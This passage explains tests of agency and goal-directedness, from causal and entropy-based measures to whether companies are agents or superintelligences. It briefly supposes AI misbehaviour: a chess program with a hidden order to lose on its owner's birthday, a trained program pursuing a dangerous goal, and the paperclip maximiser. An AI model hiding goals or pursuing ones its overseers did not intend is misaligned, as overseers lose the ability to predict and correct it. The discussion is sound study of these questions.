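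Making the families as wide as possible doesn't solve the problem. If any program can be a device description, one of them will contain a planner and a goal. If the planner takes 12 bits, the maze-solver has a device description of 40 + 12 = 52 bits, and its odds of being an agent drop from about a million to 1 to 4,096 to 1. No system's agent description could be more than 12 bits shorter than its device description, however cleverly the system behaved. Orseau and colleagues suggest giving less weight to devices that need a lot of computing time. But agent descriptions aren't penalised for the time their planning takes, so everything might then look like an agent. To balance this, they propose counting the length of each goal twice. This adjustment is meant to produce sensible answers, and it's hard to see why the right factor should be two instead of three.

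How a system works inside doesn't matter for this test. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that can choose good moves without searching ahead. Describing the network as an agent that wants to win at Go is far simpler than describing it as a device, which would take a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers. A table of stored moves that played just as well would also count as an agent, even though relying on a stored table made people doubt that Block's machine was intelligent.

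### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues that the comparison of descriptions is too narrow because it considers only what a system actually does. For example, a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe behaves as if it wanted to stop the water. It also points out that a system with a single yes-or-no decision has so few possible rules that describing it by a goal can't make the description shorter.

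"Discovering Agents" proposes testing whether a system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A company that sets its prices to make a profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that blocks a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

To test the thermostat, Kenton and colleagues imagine that the heater cools the room instead of warming it. At 19.4 °C the thermostat closes its switch and cold air comes out. The switch opens only at 20.5 °C, so it stays closed however cold the room gets. The thermostat by itself isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt when its action starts moving the room away from its set point.

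But if the designers had known that the heater would cool the room, they would probably have designed the thermostat to turn the heater on when the room was too hot. The thermostat and the process that created it do adapt when taken together, so they count as an agent. The result again depends on where we draw the system's boundary, which here has to include the earlier design process.

Kenton and colleagues say the same about reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect rewards. The training process is part of an agent because it would produce a different program in a different environment. The trained program generally isn't an agent on its own, because it usually wouldn't adapt without more training.

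A language-model agent is harder to classify because people can tell it things. Suppose a command that used to move files into an archive now deletes them. If the agent reads a notice about the change and stops using the command to tidy a folder, it has adapted much as a person would, although its training ended long ago. If it ignores the notice, it has failed in that case but may pass in others. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its account of agency in AI on Kenton and colleagues' idea. It calls this "functional agency" because the idea concerns what a system does and leaves open whether the system experiences anything.

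Kenton and colleagues' test applies only when the system is aware of the change. A person who hasn't heard about the new heater will also turn the wrong dial, and she is still an agent. Lack of information is a weaker defence for an ordinary thermostat, because there seems to be no way to inform it that its heater now cools, short of rebuilding it. If no information could change what a system does, it seems fair to count that against its being an agent.

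#### The causal procedure

To make the test precise, Kenton and colleagues distinguish between a variable and its mechanism, the rule by which the variable depends on others. One of their examples is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can choose to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with a probability of 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and on the left with a probability of 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

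0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. So it should choose right. If an experimenter changes the probability of cheese on the right to 0.1, the two chances swap, and a mouse that knows this will choose left. It should also choose left if the cheese stays where it was and the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse ends up on the wrong side three times out of four.

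The procedure for finding an agent is then as follows.

1. Change one mechanism at a time, keep the rest fixed, and see which other mechanisms respond. Here the mouse's rule for choosing responds to changes in the ice and in the placing of the cheese.
2. Cut the choice off from its effects, so that the mouse ends up in the same place whatever it chooses. If its rule stops responding, it had been responding because of what its choices could achieve.
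3. Cut each other variable off from its effects in turn. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so its position was only a means. It still responds to changes in how it gets the cheese, so the cheese is what it wants for its own sake.
4. Label the choice as a decision and the cheese as a goal, and treat decisions and goals that are linked in this way as belonging to one agent.

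The changes have to last long enough for the mouse to learn about them, which means leaving the cheese in its new place for many rounds. If the experimenter moves the cheese for only one round, the mouse can't know that it has moved, so its failure to adapt doesn't show that it isn't an agent.

For a thermostat, the variables might be the switch, the heater's output and the room's temperature. Changing how the output depends on the switch does not affect the thermostat's rule, so the procedure finds no agent. If the mechanism behind the rule includes the designers, that mechanism responds to the change and the procedure finds an agent.

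Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure gives the right diagram if certain assumptions hold, such as that every agent responds to each change in the best way available and that no two agents have the same goal. When they applied the procedure to a person and a robot who shared a goal, it wrongly treated the two as one agent. It could make the same mistake with employees of a company who share a goal.

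The result also depends on which variables one includes. Some learning programs have a part called a critic, which predicts how much reward each action will bring, and a part called an actor, which uses those predictions to choose actions. With all the variables in the model, the procedure finds two agents. With fewer variables it finds one, and Kenton and colleagues accept both diagrams as accurate. Their advice on choosing variables includes making sure it is clear how to measure and change each one. This rules out vague variables but doesn't settle whether to count one agent or two.

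### Degrees of goal-directedness

A mouse that heads for the cheese four times out of five seems less goal-directed than one that never misses. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), two of whom had also worked on "Discovering Agents", developed a measure that reflects this. Another reason they replaced the causal test is that it doesn't define which variables are mechanisms. One can write the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the test finds an agent only if they are included.

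Their measure goes back to Dennett's idea that a system has a goal to the extent that assuming the goal helps to predict it. One chooses a decision and a goal that it might serve. For each level of success that is possible, from the worst to the best, one finds the behaviour that reaches that level and is otherwise as random as possible, so as not to assume more than the goal requires. The score is the amount by which the best of these models predicts the actual behaviour better than a random guess. For a single decision with n options, this is

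MEG = the average of [ln m(action) − ln(1/n)]

where m(action) is the probability that the best model gave to the action taken. MEG stands for "maximum entropy goal-directedness", entropy being a measure of randomness.

In their example, a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right and moves towards it with a probability of 0.8. The best model also gives that move a probability of 0.8. Its average log-probability is

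0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

A random guess between two directions gets ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0 − (−0.69) = 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

The same test can be applied to a simplified thermostat in a room that is too cold half the time and too hot half the time, with a comfortable room as the supposed goal. If the thermostat always switches the right way, it scores 0.69, the same as the perfect mouse. If its switch is stuck on, it does the right thing only half the time and scores 0. If its wires are loose and the switch has no effect, it also scores 0, since a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect, as MacDermott and colleagues prove.

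The thermostat with the rewired heater scores 0.69, because a system that always makes things worse is as predictable from the goal as one that always makes them better. MacDermott and colleagues say one could put a minus sign in front of such scores, which would distinguish the rewired thermostat from the working one. The working one would still get the maximum score, although Kenton and colleagues don't count it as an agent on its own.

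Scores also increase with the number of decisions. A thermostat that made a thousand correct choices could score about 690, a thousand times as much as a mouse that made one. This makes sense if the score measures the evidence for a goal, which is how MacDermott and colleagues interpret it. The difference doesn't mean that the thermostat was a thousand times as goal-directed as the mouse.

They tested the measure on a simulated agent in a grid of 4 by 10 squares. The agent tries to get from one corner to another without falling off a cliff along the edge between them, while a wind sometimes blows it towards the cliff. In the first experiment they replaced more and more of its moves with random ones. Its score for the goal that the environment rewarded fell from 2.4 when a tenth of its moves were random to 0.2 when half were.

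In the second experiment the agent always acted in the best way, but its goal became easier as the target grew from one square to four. The score fell from 37.8 with one square to 16.8 with three, and was 18.9 with four. Reaching a large target is weaker evidence that an agent was aiming at it. MacDermott and colleagues then used a program to search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, and the score for that goal stayed between about 32 and 35 throughout. The agent always went to the nearest part of the target, so it looked as if its goal was to reach only those squares.

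This search for the best goal needs a limit. If the goal may concern the system's own actions, anything that follows a fixed rule gets the highest possible score. The thermostat that is stuck on does not have the goal of a comfortable room, but it perfectly achieves the goal of being on. For the same reason, MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would tell us little. For a language-model agent, one would have to choose a goal concerning something its text affects, such as whether the user's files end up in the right folders. If nobody tests for the goal the agent is pursuing, the agent's score will be misleadingly low.

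MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a worry like Shah's applies to their measure, because it covers only the situations in which a system has been running. The chess program with orders to lose on its owner's birthday would score highly for trying to win. They suggest that deliberately changing the environment, as Kenton and colleagues do, might distinguish a system's true goals from those that have only fitted its behaviour so far, but they leave this to future work. They also think that looking inside the system to see what it is pursuing might help, though methods for doing so were still at an early stage.

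*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that their definition has conceptual and technical problems, that looking for goals inside a system has its own difficulties, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It recommends studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents. These simulations might explain where such behaviour comes from, but researchers would still need a way to recognise it.

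### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem with all these tests is unavoidable. Its definition, taken largely from the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and his colleagues, counts a system as an agent if it meets four conditions.

1. It has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings.
2. It is the source of its own actions.
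3. It has a goal.
4. It adapts what it does to what it senses, in pursuit of the goal.

They claim that applying each of these conditions requires a choice that the system itself doesn't determine. Together, the four choices make up a reference frame, and a system can be an agent in one frame but not in another.

The physicist Niels Bohr used the example of a person holding a stick to show how the boundary between an agent and its surroundings can be drawn in different places. The stick may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on whether the person is using it to feel the way or to push things. Similarly, one can ask whether a thermostat's boiler is part of the agent or part of its surroundings.

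Under the second condition, a bird that flaps its wings is the source of the movement, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it isn't. To decide such cases in general, Abel and colleagues rely on causal models like those of Kenton and colleagues, and the answer can depend on which variables the model includes.

Anything that produces an output can seem to have a goal. A rock could be said to have the goal of rolling downhill, or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A broken thermostat whose output is always 20° could be said to have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°. The goal of collecting a reward that is zero whatever happens fits every possible system. Excluding such goals requires a further principle, such as a preference for goals that are simple or useful for making predictions.

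The last condition depends on what counts as adapting. An ordinary thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts, but not if its rule has to change. A different thermostat could try out its switch each morning and, if the room gets colder when it should get warmer, swap "on" and "off" for the rest of the day. It would pass the rewired-heater test. But if we treat the morning trial as part of a longer rule that never changes, this thermostat doesn't adapt either. Abel and colleagues cite an earlier proof that every policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes one considers meaningful.

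Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, but that doesn't follow from frame-dependence alone. If the choices were arbitrary, we could decide whether a company is an agent as we pleased. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 200 km/h relative to the track. The passenger's speed depends on the frame, but it isn't arbitrary, because once we choose the track there is only one right answer. Frames for agency are less precise than frames in physics. Physicists have exact rules for converting a speed from one frame to another, while Abel and colleagues say that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their main claim.

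Some verdicts also depend on the frame much more than others. In the invented example about description lengths, a change of seven bits would be enough to reclassify the thermostat from a device to an agent, but the maze-solver would remain an agent unless the lengths changed by more than 20 bits. Anyone can rig the description language to produce any result, as Leike and Hutter did with the measure of universal intelligence. But someone who has to rig it to call the maze-solver a device has a much weaker case than someone who calls the thermostat a device.

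Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a frame, though they mention predictive power as a possible principle. The purpose of the question often helps to decide. An engineer who wants to know why a bedroom is cold doesn't need a frame that includes the thermostat's designers. Someone who wants to know whether a trained program might pursue a dangerous goal should probably include the training process, since Kenton and colleagues think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

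A comparison is fair only if it uses the same frame for both systems. If a company is judged together with the managers who can change how it works, but a thermostat is judged without the people who designed it, only the company will seem to adapt. If the designers count as part of the thermostat, it also passes Kenton and colleagues' test.

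## Whether an organisation is an agent

According to step 3 of the argument about organisations, a company senses, decides and acts towards a goal. People often take this for granted when they say that Microsoft intends to increase its profits, or that a government fears a recession. But such statements could be shorthand for what certain managers intend and certain ministers fear, in which case the only agents are the people.

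The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit have long argued that some organisations are agents in their own right. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, gives three conditions for being an agent:

- It has states that represent how things are, which are its beliefs.
- It has states that motivate it, which are its desires or goals.
- It can act on its environment in pursuit of its goals and in line with its beliefs.

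List's own example is wanting tea, believing that there is some in the kitchen, and going there to get it.

### Beliefs and goals without a brain

List relies on functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of what it does, whatever it is made of. On this view, a company could have beliefs and goals even though it has no brain.

Suppose the managers of a bakery company agree on a forecast that it will sell 1,000 loaves a day next month. The buyers order flour for 1,000 loaves a day, and the shift manager calls in enough bakers to make them. When sales fall, the managers lower the forecast and the buyers order less flour. The forecast works much like a person's belief, because evidence changes it and it affects what the company does. If somebody had filed the forecast and nobody had used it, it wouldn't be a belief of the company, even if it looked official. A profit target can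 work as a goal in the same way, if managers choose between plans by asking which will meet it.

The shift manager doesn't have to believe the forecast of 1,000 loaves. She may expect to sell only 800 and still call in enough bakers to make 1,000, because her job is to staff the shift according to the forecast.

List's main argument that such agents are real is that we can't explain what organisations do without them. Economists explain what firms do by treating each firm as a rational agent, and some theories of international relations do the same with states. List argues that if we have to treat something as an agent to explain its behaviour, we have a provisional reason to think it is one, just as physicists have reason to believe in gravity. He even suggests that a profit-maximising firm may fit the economists' picture of a self-interested, rational agent better than any human does.

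The weak point in this argument is "have to", because someone patient enough could try to explain the bakery by listing what each employee believes and wants. List therefore needs a reason to think the company's attitudes are more than a summary of its members'. List and Pettit find one in a puzzle about courts.

### The discursive dilemma

Three judges have to decide whether someone is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if there was a valid contract (P) and he broke it (Q).

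| | P: valid contract | Q: breach | P and Q: liable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and rejects "P and Q". The defendant therefore wins if the court votes only on liability, but loses if it votes on P and Q separately and draws the conclusion from those votes. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this the discursive dilemma.

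In another of their examples, three employees who own their company must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss. Each employee rejects a different one of these premises and accepts the other two. So a majority accepts each premise, but all three employees reject the conclusion.

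The dilemma can also arise when a group votes on issues at different times. A political party might decide by majority in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending, and its earlier decisions limit what it can consistently say. Pettit (2003) argues in *Groups with Minds of Their Own* that any group that declares purposes will face the dilemma and have to impose reason on its collective judgements.

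### The impossibility theorem

One might hope to find a better voting rule. List and Pettit prove that no rule of a certain kind will always work. They want the group's judgements to be

- complete: for every proposition at issue, the group accepts either it or its negation;
- consistent: the group never accepts both a proposition and its negation;
- deductively closed: the group accepts any proposition at issue that follows from others it accepts.

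They also set three conditions for the rule that turns the members' judgements into the group's.

- **Universal domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of members' views, as long as each member's own views are complete, consistent and deductively closed.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference which member holds which set of views.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and it depends on them in the same way for every proposition.

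According to the theorem, when two or more people judge P, Q, "P and Q" and the negation of "P and Q", no rule for combining their judgements meets all three conditions and always gives group judgements that are complete, consistent and deductively closed.

The case of the three judges is enough to show why. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters can matter. P, Q and "not both P and Q" each have two supporters, so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, then P and Q commit it to "P and Q", which contradicts the third. If it accepts none, then completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", since it hasn't accepted the negation. But "P and Q" implies P, which it hasn't accepted either. The same reasoning works for any larger odd number of people, with suitable votes for the extra members. With an even number, half can accept "P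 and Q" while the other half reject it, so a group that only counts supporters must accept both the proposition and its negation or neither.

So requiring a two-thirds majority wouldn't help, and nor would any other rule that treats people and propositions alike.

### A view that most members reject

List and Pettit's best-known solution is to give up systematicity. The court can vote on the premises and let them determine the conclusion. It then holds the defendant liable, although two of the three judges think he isn't. If the employees follow the same procedure, they give up their pay rise, although none of them thinks they should.

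Even without the theorem, the judges' votes show that a consistent group must sometimes hold a view that most of its members reject. The three majority views contradict one another, so any complete and consistent set of views must go against the majority at least once. The theorem extends the problem beyond majority voting.

But the "must" depends on conditions that a group can avoid. Its members' views may happen to fit together. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) proves that the paradox disappears if the members' views have "unidimensional alignment", which means that the members can stand in a line so that, for every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. With an odd number of members, the person in the middle is then always in the majority, so the majority's views are that person's views and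 are as consistent as hers. The three judges can't line up like this. Judge 1 is alone in the vote on liability, judge 2 in the vote on Q and judge 3 in the vote on P, so all three would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two. Discussion may bring members' views into alignment, but a group can't count on it.

A group can also leave some questions unanswered. If it votes on k propositions, it can accept only those that more than (k − 1)/k of its members support. With three propositions, that means more than two thirds. Fewer than a third of the members then disagree with each accepted view, so at least one member agrees with all of them, and the group's views can't contradict one another unless that member's do. But the three judges would reach no verdict on anything, because no view has more than two supporters. List and Pettit think that most groups working like this would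 get nothing done.

Finally, if one person decided everything, the group might hold many views that most members reject, but they would all be that person's views. Moen points out in *Redundant Group Agency* that a group controlled by one person or a fixed subgroup isn't an agent in its own right. So the fact that most members reject a view doesn't show that the view is the group's own. The employees' decision is better evidence because no individual holds that view.

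Even that decision is fully determined by the employees' views on the premises and the rule for combining them. List accepts that the members' attitudes may determine the group's, but he claims that the group's attitude to a proposition needn't depend only on the members' attitudes to that same proposition. So we can't find out what a company believes just by polling its staff on the question. This independence is fairly modest, and it doesn't require a group mind beyond the people and their rules.

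#### When members vote strategically

Moen thinks that the rules that make a group consistent also give its members a reason to lie. If the court votes on the premises, judge 2 knows that her honest vote that the contract was valid will help produce a verdict she thinks is wrong. If she votes against it, only judge 1 supports that premise, so the court finds that there was no valid contract and the defendant is not liable. Judge 3 has the same reason to lie about the breach.

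The court now denies that there was a valid contract, although two of its three judges believe there was. If those two are right, the court has a false belief that doesn't come from any mistake about the evidence. Someone who took the intentional stance towards the court would then expect it to find the contract valid, but could predict its decision better by knowing what each judge wanted. Moen concludes that treating groups as agents helps to explain them only in ideal circumstances.

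This is a serious problem for companies, where sales managers may give low forecasts so they can beat their targets. But people can also believe what suits them, and we still treat them as agents. Moen's reply depends on the claim that individuals, unlike groups, don't consist of several agents. Even if he is right, his objection counts most against groups whose members care about different outcomes and can hide what they think. Managers have less room to mislead a bakery that measures its sales at the till than one that asks them for estimates.

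### Companies, crowds and generations

List doesn't count every collection of people as an agent. The pedestrians on a street aren't one, because supposing that they are doesn't make anything about them easier to explain. Workers on strike may act together on purpose, but he thinks the agents are still the individual workers.

Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing purposes, individual acquiescence, authorising a voice, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. A company such as a bakery can have all five. If its flour supplier goes bankrupt, it can find another. Its staff go along with decisions they wouldn't have made themselves. Its rules determine who can speak for it, and its directors can check that its new announcements are consistent with earlier ones. It can sign a ten-year lease and keep paying the rent after everyone who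 signed has left.

A crowd leaving a stadium has none of these. When it flows round a parked van, each person is just walking round the van to get home, though the crowd's movement might look like flexibility. A generation is even less like an agent in some ways, because its members never all meet. It can have enormous effects without being an agent, even if people may say that it chose cheap flights over a stable climate. Nobody could sign an agreement on its behalf, and its members never accepted any procedure for deciding what it thinks.

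A crowd can turn into an agent if it elects a committee and agrees to follow it. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds this puzzling. On Pettit's account, a set of people becomes a group agent by undertaking to reason as a group, but only something that is already an agent seems able to undertake anything. One answer is that the founders can each promise, as individuals, to follow certain rules, and the group can then make its first decision under those rules.

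### The case for individuals only

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling argued in 1976 that a firm is a legal fiction that serves as a nexus, or meeting point, for contracts between individuals. They said that its behaviour, like a market's, results from many people's choices. On this view, a company has no wants of its own, just as the wheat market has none.

Their theory can explain behaviour that "the company wants profit" can't. Suppose that a luxurious office costs £100,000 and is worth £20,000 to the manager. If she owns the whole company, she bears the full cost and doesn't buy it. If she owns a tenth, it costs her £10,000, so she has a reason to buy it although the company loses money. Anyone who assumes that the company pursues profit will wrongly predict that it won't buy the office.

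But contracts don't rule out a group agent. Employees have agreed, within limits, to act on their company's decisions, whereas the wheat market has no board and nobody in it has agreed to act on the market's decisions. If a company's contracts set up a procedure for forming beliefs, setting goals and acting on them, the agent may consist of those contracts.

Some philosophers object that only individuals perform actions. On Kirk Ludwig's analysis, "we pushed the car" describes one event to which each of us contributed, and the only agents are the individuals. Manuel Velasquez has argued since the 1980s that corporations aren't morally responsible for anything they do, because people carry out every corporate act. In *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?*, Bhargava and Velasquez (2019) argue that, whether or not corporations have beliefs and intentions,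 a corporation would nearly always have an excuse, because it can act only through its members and can't refuse what they put into it. They compare it to someone who has to commit a crime because an evil neuroscientist has altered his brain.

A company can lease a building even though, as they rightly say, a person has to sign the lease. An employee's signature binds the company because the company's rules authorise her to sign, and the company, not the employee, owes the rent, even if she resigns the next day. The comparison with the neuroscientist is also less convincing for the employees who gave up their pay rise, since none of them wanted the group to give it up. Their votes produced that decision only together with a rule for combining them.

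Velasquez also warns that if people see a corporation as a whole person and its members as mere parts, they may be tempted to sacrifice the members to it. This is a good reason not to value companies as we value people, but it isn't evidence about whether companies have goals.

### Whose goal is it?

A company may have procedures for acting but no single, stable goal. In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described firms as coalitions whose members bargain over the firm's goals. In the bakery, the sales staff might want full shelves, the bakers might want long runs of the same loaf, and the accountants might want less waste. They settle on targets that each group can accept, and deal with conflicts between the targets one at a time, as they come up.

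This is a good objection to the table at the start, which gave a company's goal as "typically, value for shareholders", though it does less damage to the claim that a company is an agent. People also have several aims that compete for their time, and a bargain can guide a company's actions while the bargain lasts. But we have to test the company against the right goals. A bakery that aims to keep its shelves full and its waste below 5% will look irrational to someone who assumes it is maximising profit.

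A majority's preferences may not even form an order. Suppose that three directors rank three plans.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director 1 | Expand | New product | Dividend |
| Director 2 | New product | Dividend | Expand |
| Director 3 | Dividend | Expand | New product |

Two of the three directors prefer expanding to the new product, two prefer the new product to the dividend, and two prefer the dividend to expanding. If the company would pay a small fee to move to any plan that a majority prefers, a consultant could lead it from the new product to expansion, then to the dividend, and back to the new product. The company would then have paid three fees to return to its original plan.

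The economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about combining people's preferences into one ranking. List and Pettit's companion paper, also called *Aggregating sets of judgments*, compares it with their own result. The two results are related, but neither follows trivially from the other. A company therefore faces similar but distinct problems in deciding what to believe and what to want.

The usual reply is that individuals are inconsistent too. The psychologist Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people's choices between gambles were circular in much the same way. If an agent had to have perfectly consistent preferences, there might be no human agents.

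That is a fair reply to anyone who says that a cycle rules out agency. But the directors' cycle arises even though each director's preferences are consistent, so making the directors more rational wouldn't remove it. The company needs a rule for choosing, such as voting on two plans and then putting the winner against the third. If expansion faces the new product first, expansion wins and then loses to the dividend. If the new product faces the dividend first, the new product wins and then loses to expansion. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the plan, and if the same person always sets the order, the company's goal may really be that person's.

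### When the market changes

The bakery can show how the tests for agency apply to a company. Suppose each loaf costs £1 to make, and a rival then opens across the street.

| | Loaves sold at £3.00 | Daily profit | Loaves sold at £2.50 | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rival opens | 1,000 | £2,000 | 1,200 | £1,800 |
| Afterwards | 500 | £1,000 | 1,000 | £1,500 |

The intentional stance predicts that a company that wants profit and knows these figures will charge £3.00 before the rival opens and £2.50 afterwards. If it does, the stance has predicted a change that the rule "charge £3.00" does not predict. If its managers always charge three times what a loaf costs to make, the price will stay at £3.00, and the £3.00 rule predicts better.

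Kenton and colleagues' causal test also depends on whether the company changed its price because of what the change would achieve. The state could, for example, guarantee the bakery a profit of £1,000 a day whatever it charges. If the bakery then stops responding to its rival, it had been cutting its price for profit. If it still cuts the price, it may have wanted to keep its customers.

Finding out whether a company adapts requires watching the same company throughout. Suppose that ten bakeries never change their prices, and that the five charging £3.00 close after cheaper rivals arrive. The average price falls, as it would if all ten had adapted, but none of them has.

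A company whose managers notice the rival and cut the price passes both tests, but so would a baker who worked alone. The tests show that something in the company is adapting in pursuit of a goal, but that could be one manager, or several who want the same thing. To show that the group itself is adapting, one needs a case like the employees' pay rise, in which the group's procedure leads to a decision that the members' own views on the question wouldn't have predicted. Well-organised companies can probably meet List's three conditions, but many decisions that people attribute to a company may be made by one person.

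### What group agents share with AI

List argues that group agents and AI systems can both pursue goals and affect society without being individual humans. Both tend to combine information from several sources, and both must stay reasonably consistent as a whole and revise their beliefs when new information comes in. He even calls group agents special cases of AI, with social "hardware" in place of electronic hardware.

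The hardware makes some difference, because a group agent consists of humans, whereas humans typically only design an AI system and start it running. Bhargava and Velasquez illustrate this with a program for approving mortgages, written by a racist programmer. If he later gives up his racist beliefs, the program keeps making the same racist decisions, but if everyone in a racist company gave up such beliefs, they would start to remove its racist policies.

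None of List's three conditions requires consciousness. The bakery's forecast can function as a belief even if the bakery experiences nothing, and the manager who lies awake worrying about sales is having her own experience, not the bakery's. List also separates consciousness from agency in AI. If an AI system ever became conscious, there might be a case for giving it a stronger moral status, but he considers this very hypothetical.

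Responsibility also requires more than agency. A dog can want its dinner and know where to find it, but it can't judge whether taking someone else's is wrong. List holds that an agent is fit to be held responsible only if it can make moral judgements about its choices and respond to them, has the information it needs to do so, and controls what it chooses. He thinks a company can meet these conditions if it has suitable procedures, such as an ethics committee whose findings change what the company does, and that an AI system could in principle meet them too.

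List is partly concerned about cases in which no individual seems responsible enough. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the ferry company, but the courts didn't hold any individual responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. List suggests that holding the company itself responsible might have closed that gap in responsibility. Bhargava and Velasquez reply that a terrible event doesn't create a fixed amount of responsibility that somebody has to bear. List agrees that a gap isn't enough by itself, since nobody blames a hurricane for its damage. Whether the ferry company was to blame therefore depends on whether it could have recognised that its safety procedures were unacceptable and changed them.

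## Whether an organisation is an AI or a superintelligence

A company that is an agent might still not be an artificial intelligence, but Kuipers argues in lecture slides that corporations are both. A corporation is an agent because it can own property, sign contracts, employ people and stand trial for crimes. It is intelligent because it gathers information, has goals, plans how to reach them and carries out the plans. It is artificial because the state creates it through a legal agreement.

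The tests for "agent" and "artificial" are easy to pass. Suppose a lawyer registers a company to hide who owns a yacht. The company has no staff and no plans, but it counts as an agent because it can own the yacht, sign a mooring contract and lose a lawsuit. It counts as artificial because the state created it in the usual way. A car maker passes both tests too, so only the test for intelligence can distinguish the two companies.

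Kuipers is cautious about that test. He says in his slides that a corporation's intelligence is only partly distinct from that of its members, and that it needs human intelligence as a component, "at least for now". In his paper, he adds that corporations have no imagination of their own, and that Apple relied on Steve Jobs to picture products that didn't exist yet. He also cites Apple's removal of Jobs in 1985 as proof that the company and its founder were separate agents. But in the slides he calls the removal a mistake, which Apple corrected in 1997 by bringing Jobs back. The example shows that a company can act against its most powerful member, but not that the company is more intelligent than that member.

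The idea is much older than computers. Thomas Hobbes opened *Leviathan* (1651) by asking why we shouldn't say that a watch, which moves itself by springs and wheels, has an artificial life. He then described the state as an "artificial man", with sovereignty for its soul, officials for its joints, and reward and punishment for its nerves. Hobbes claimed that people build states and that a state moves itself as a body does, but not that it is more intelligent than its subjects.

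In his essay *The First Machine Intelligences* (2019), the computer designer Danny Hillis called nation-states and corporations hybrid superintelligences. He described them as made of people and information technology, with goals of their own that don't always suit the people who created them. The novelist Charles Stross was more interested in their goals than in their intelligence. In a 2017 talk he called corporations very old, very slow AIs and compared them to the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that turns everything into paperclips because it has no other goal. Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords* describes corporations as sociopaths that fulfil their missions without caring about people, but adds that they have also been a great force for good.

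David Runciman, a historian of political thought, returned to Hobbes in *The Handover* (2023). He argues that people gave much of their power to artificial agents centuries ago, when they built modern states and corporations, and that a lot now depends on how those agents use AI. His argument mostly depends on states and companies being powerful, long-lived and hard to control, while Hillis's depends on the much stronger claim that they think better than people do.

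### Work that divides and work that doesn't

The main reply to Hillis is that organisations are superhuman only at work that people can divide among themselves. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an Arbital article by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, compares designing aircraft with playing the board game Go. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could alone. But a company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have done little more than find the strongest player among its employees, who would still have lost to the world champion.

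AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, applies Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence to corporations. They come closest to collective superintelligence, because they can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. They aren't speed superintelligences, since no number of people could program an operating system in a minute.

The limit on speed follows from a formula that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence, and n people share the rest equally, the job gets faster by a factor of

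1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If a tenth of the work must be done in sequence, a thousand people finish about 9.9 times as fast as one person, and a million people not quite 10 times as fast. The formula leaves out the time people spend in meetings, so it overestimates how fast large organisations work.

This limit concerns how long one job takes. An insurance company with a thousand clerks can settle a thousand simple claims in the time one clerk takes to settle one, but each customer still waits at least that long, and usually longer.

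AISafety.info's example for quality is general relativity. Ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent it, because Einstein was thinking at a higher level. A simple model gives this some support. In the model, each physicist has one idea, the quality of ideas follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and the group always picks the best idea.

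| People | Average quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 123 |
| 100 | 138 |
| 1,000 | 149 |
| 10,000 | 158 |

Each tenfold increase in people adds less than the one before. If Einstein's ordinary ideas scored 170, he would usually beat all ten thousand.

The model overestimates organisations because it assumes that they recognise the best idea. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that expert commentators thought was a mistake but that turned out to be excellent. A company's Go committee would probably have rejected the move if a junior employee had suggested it.

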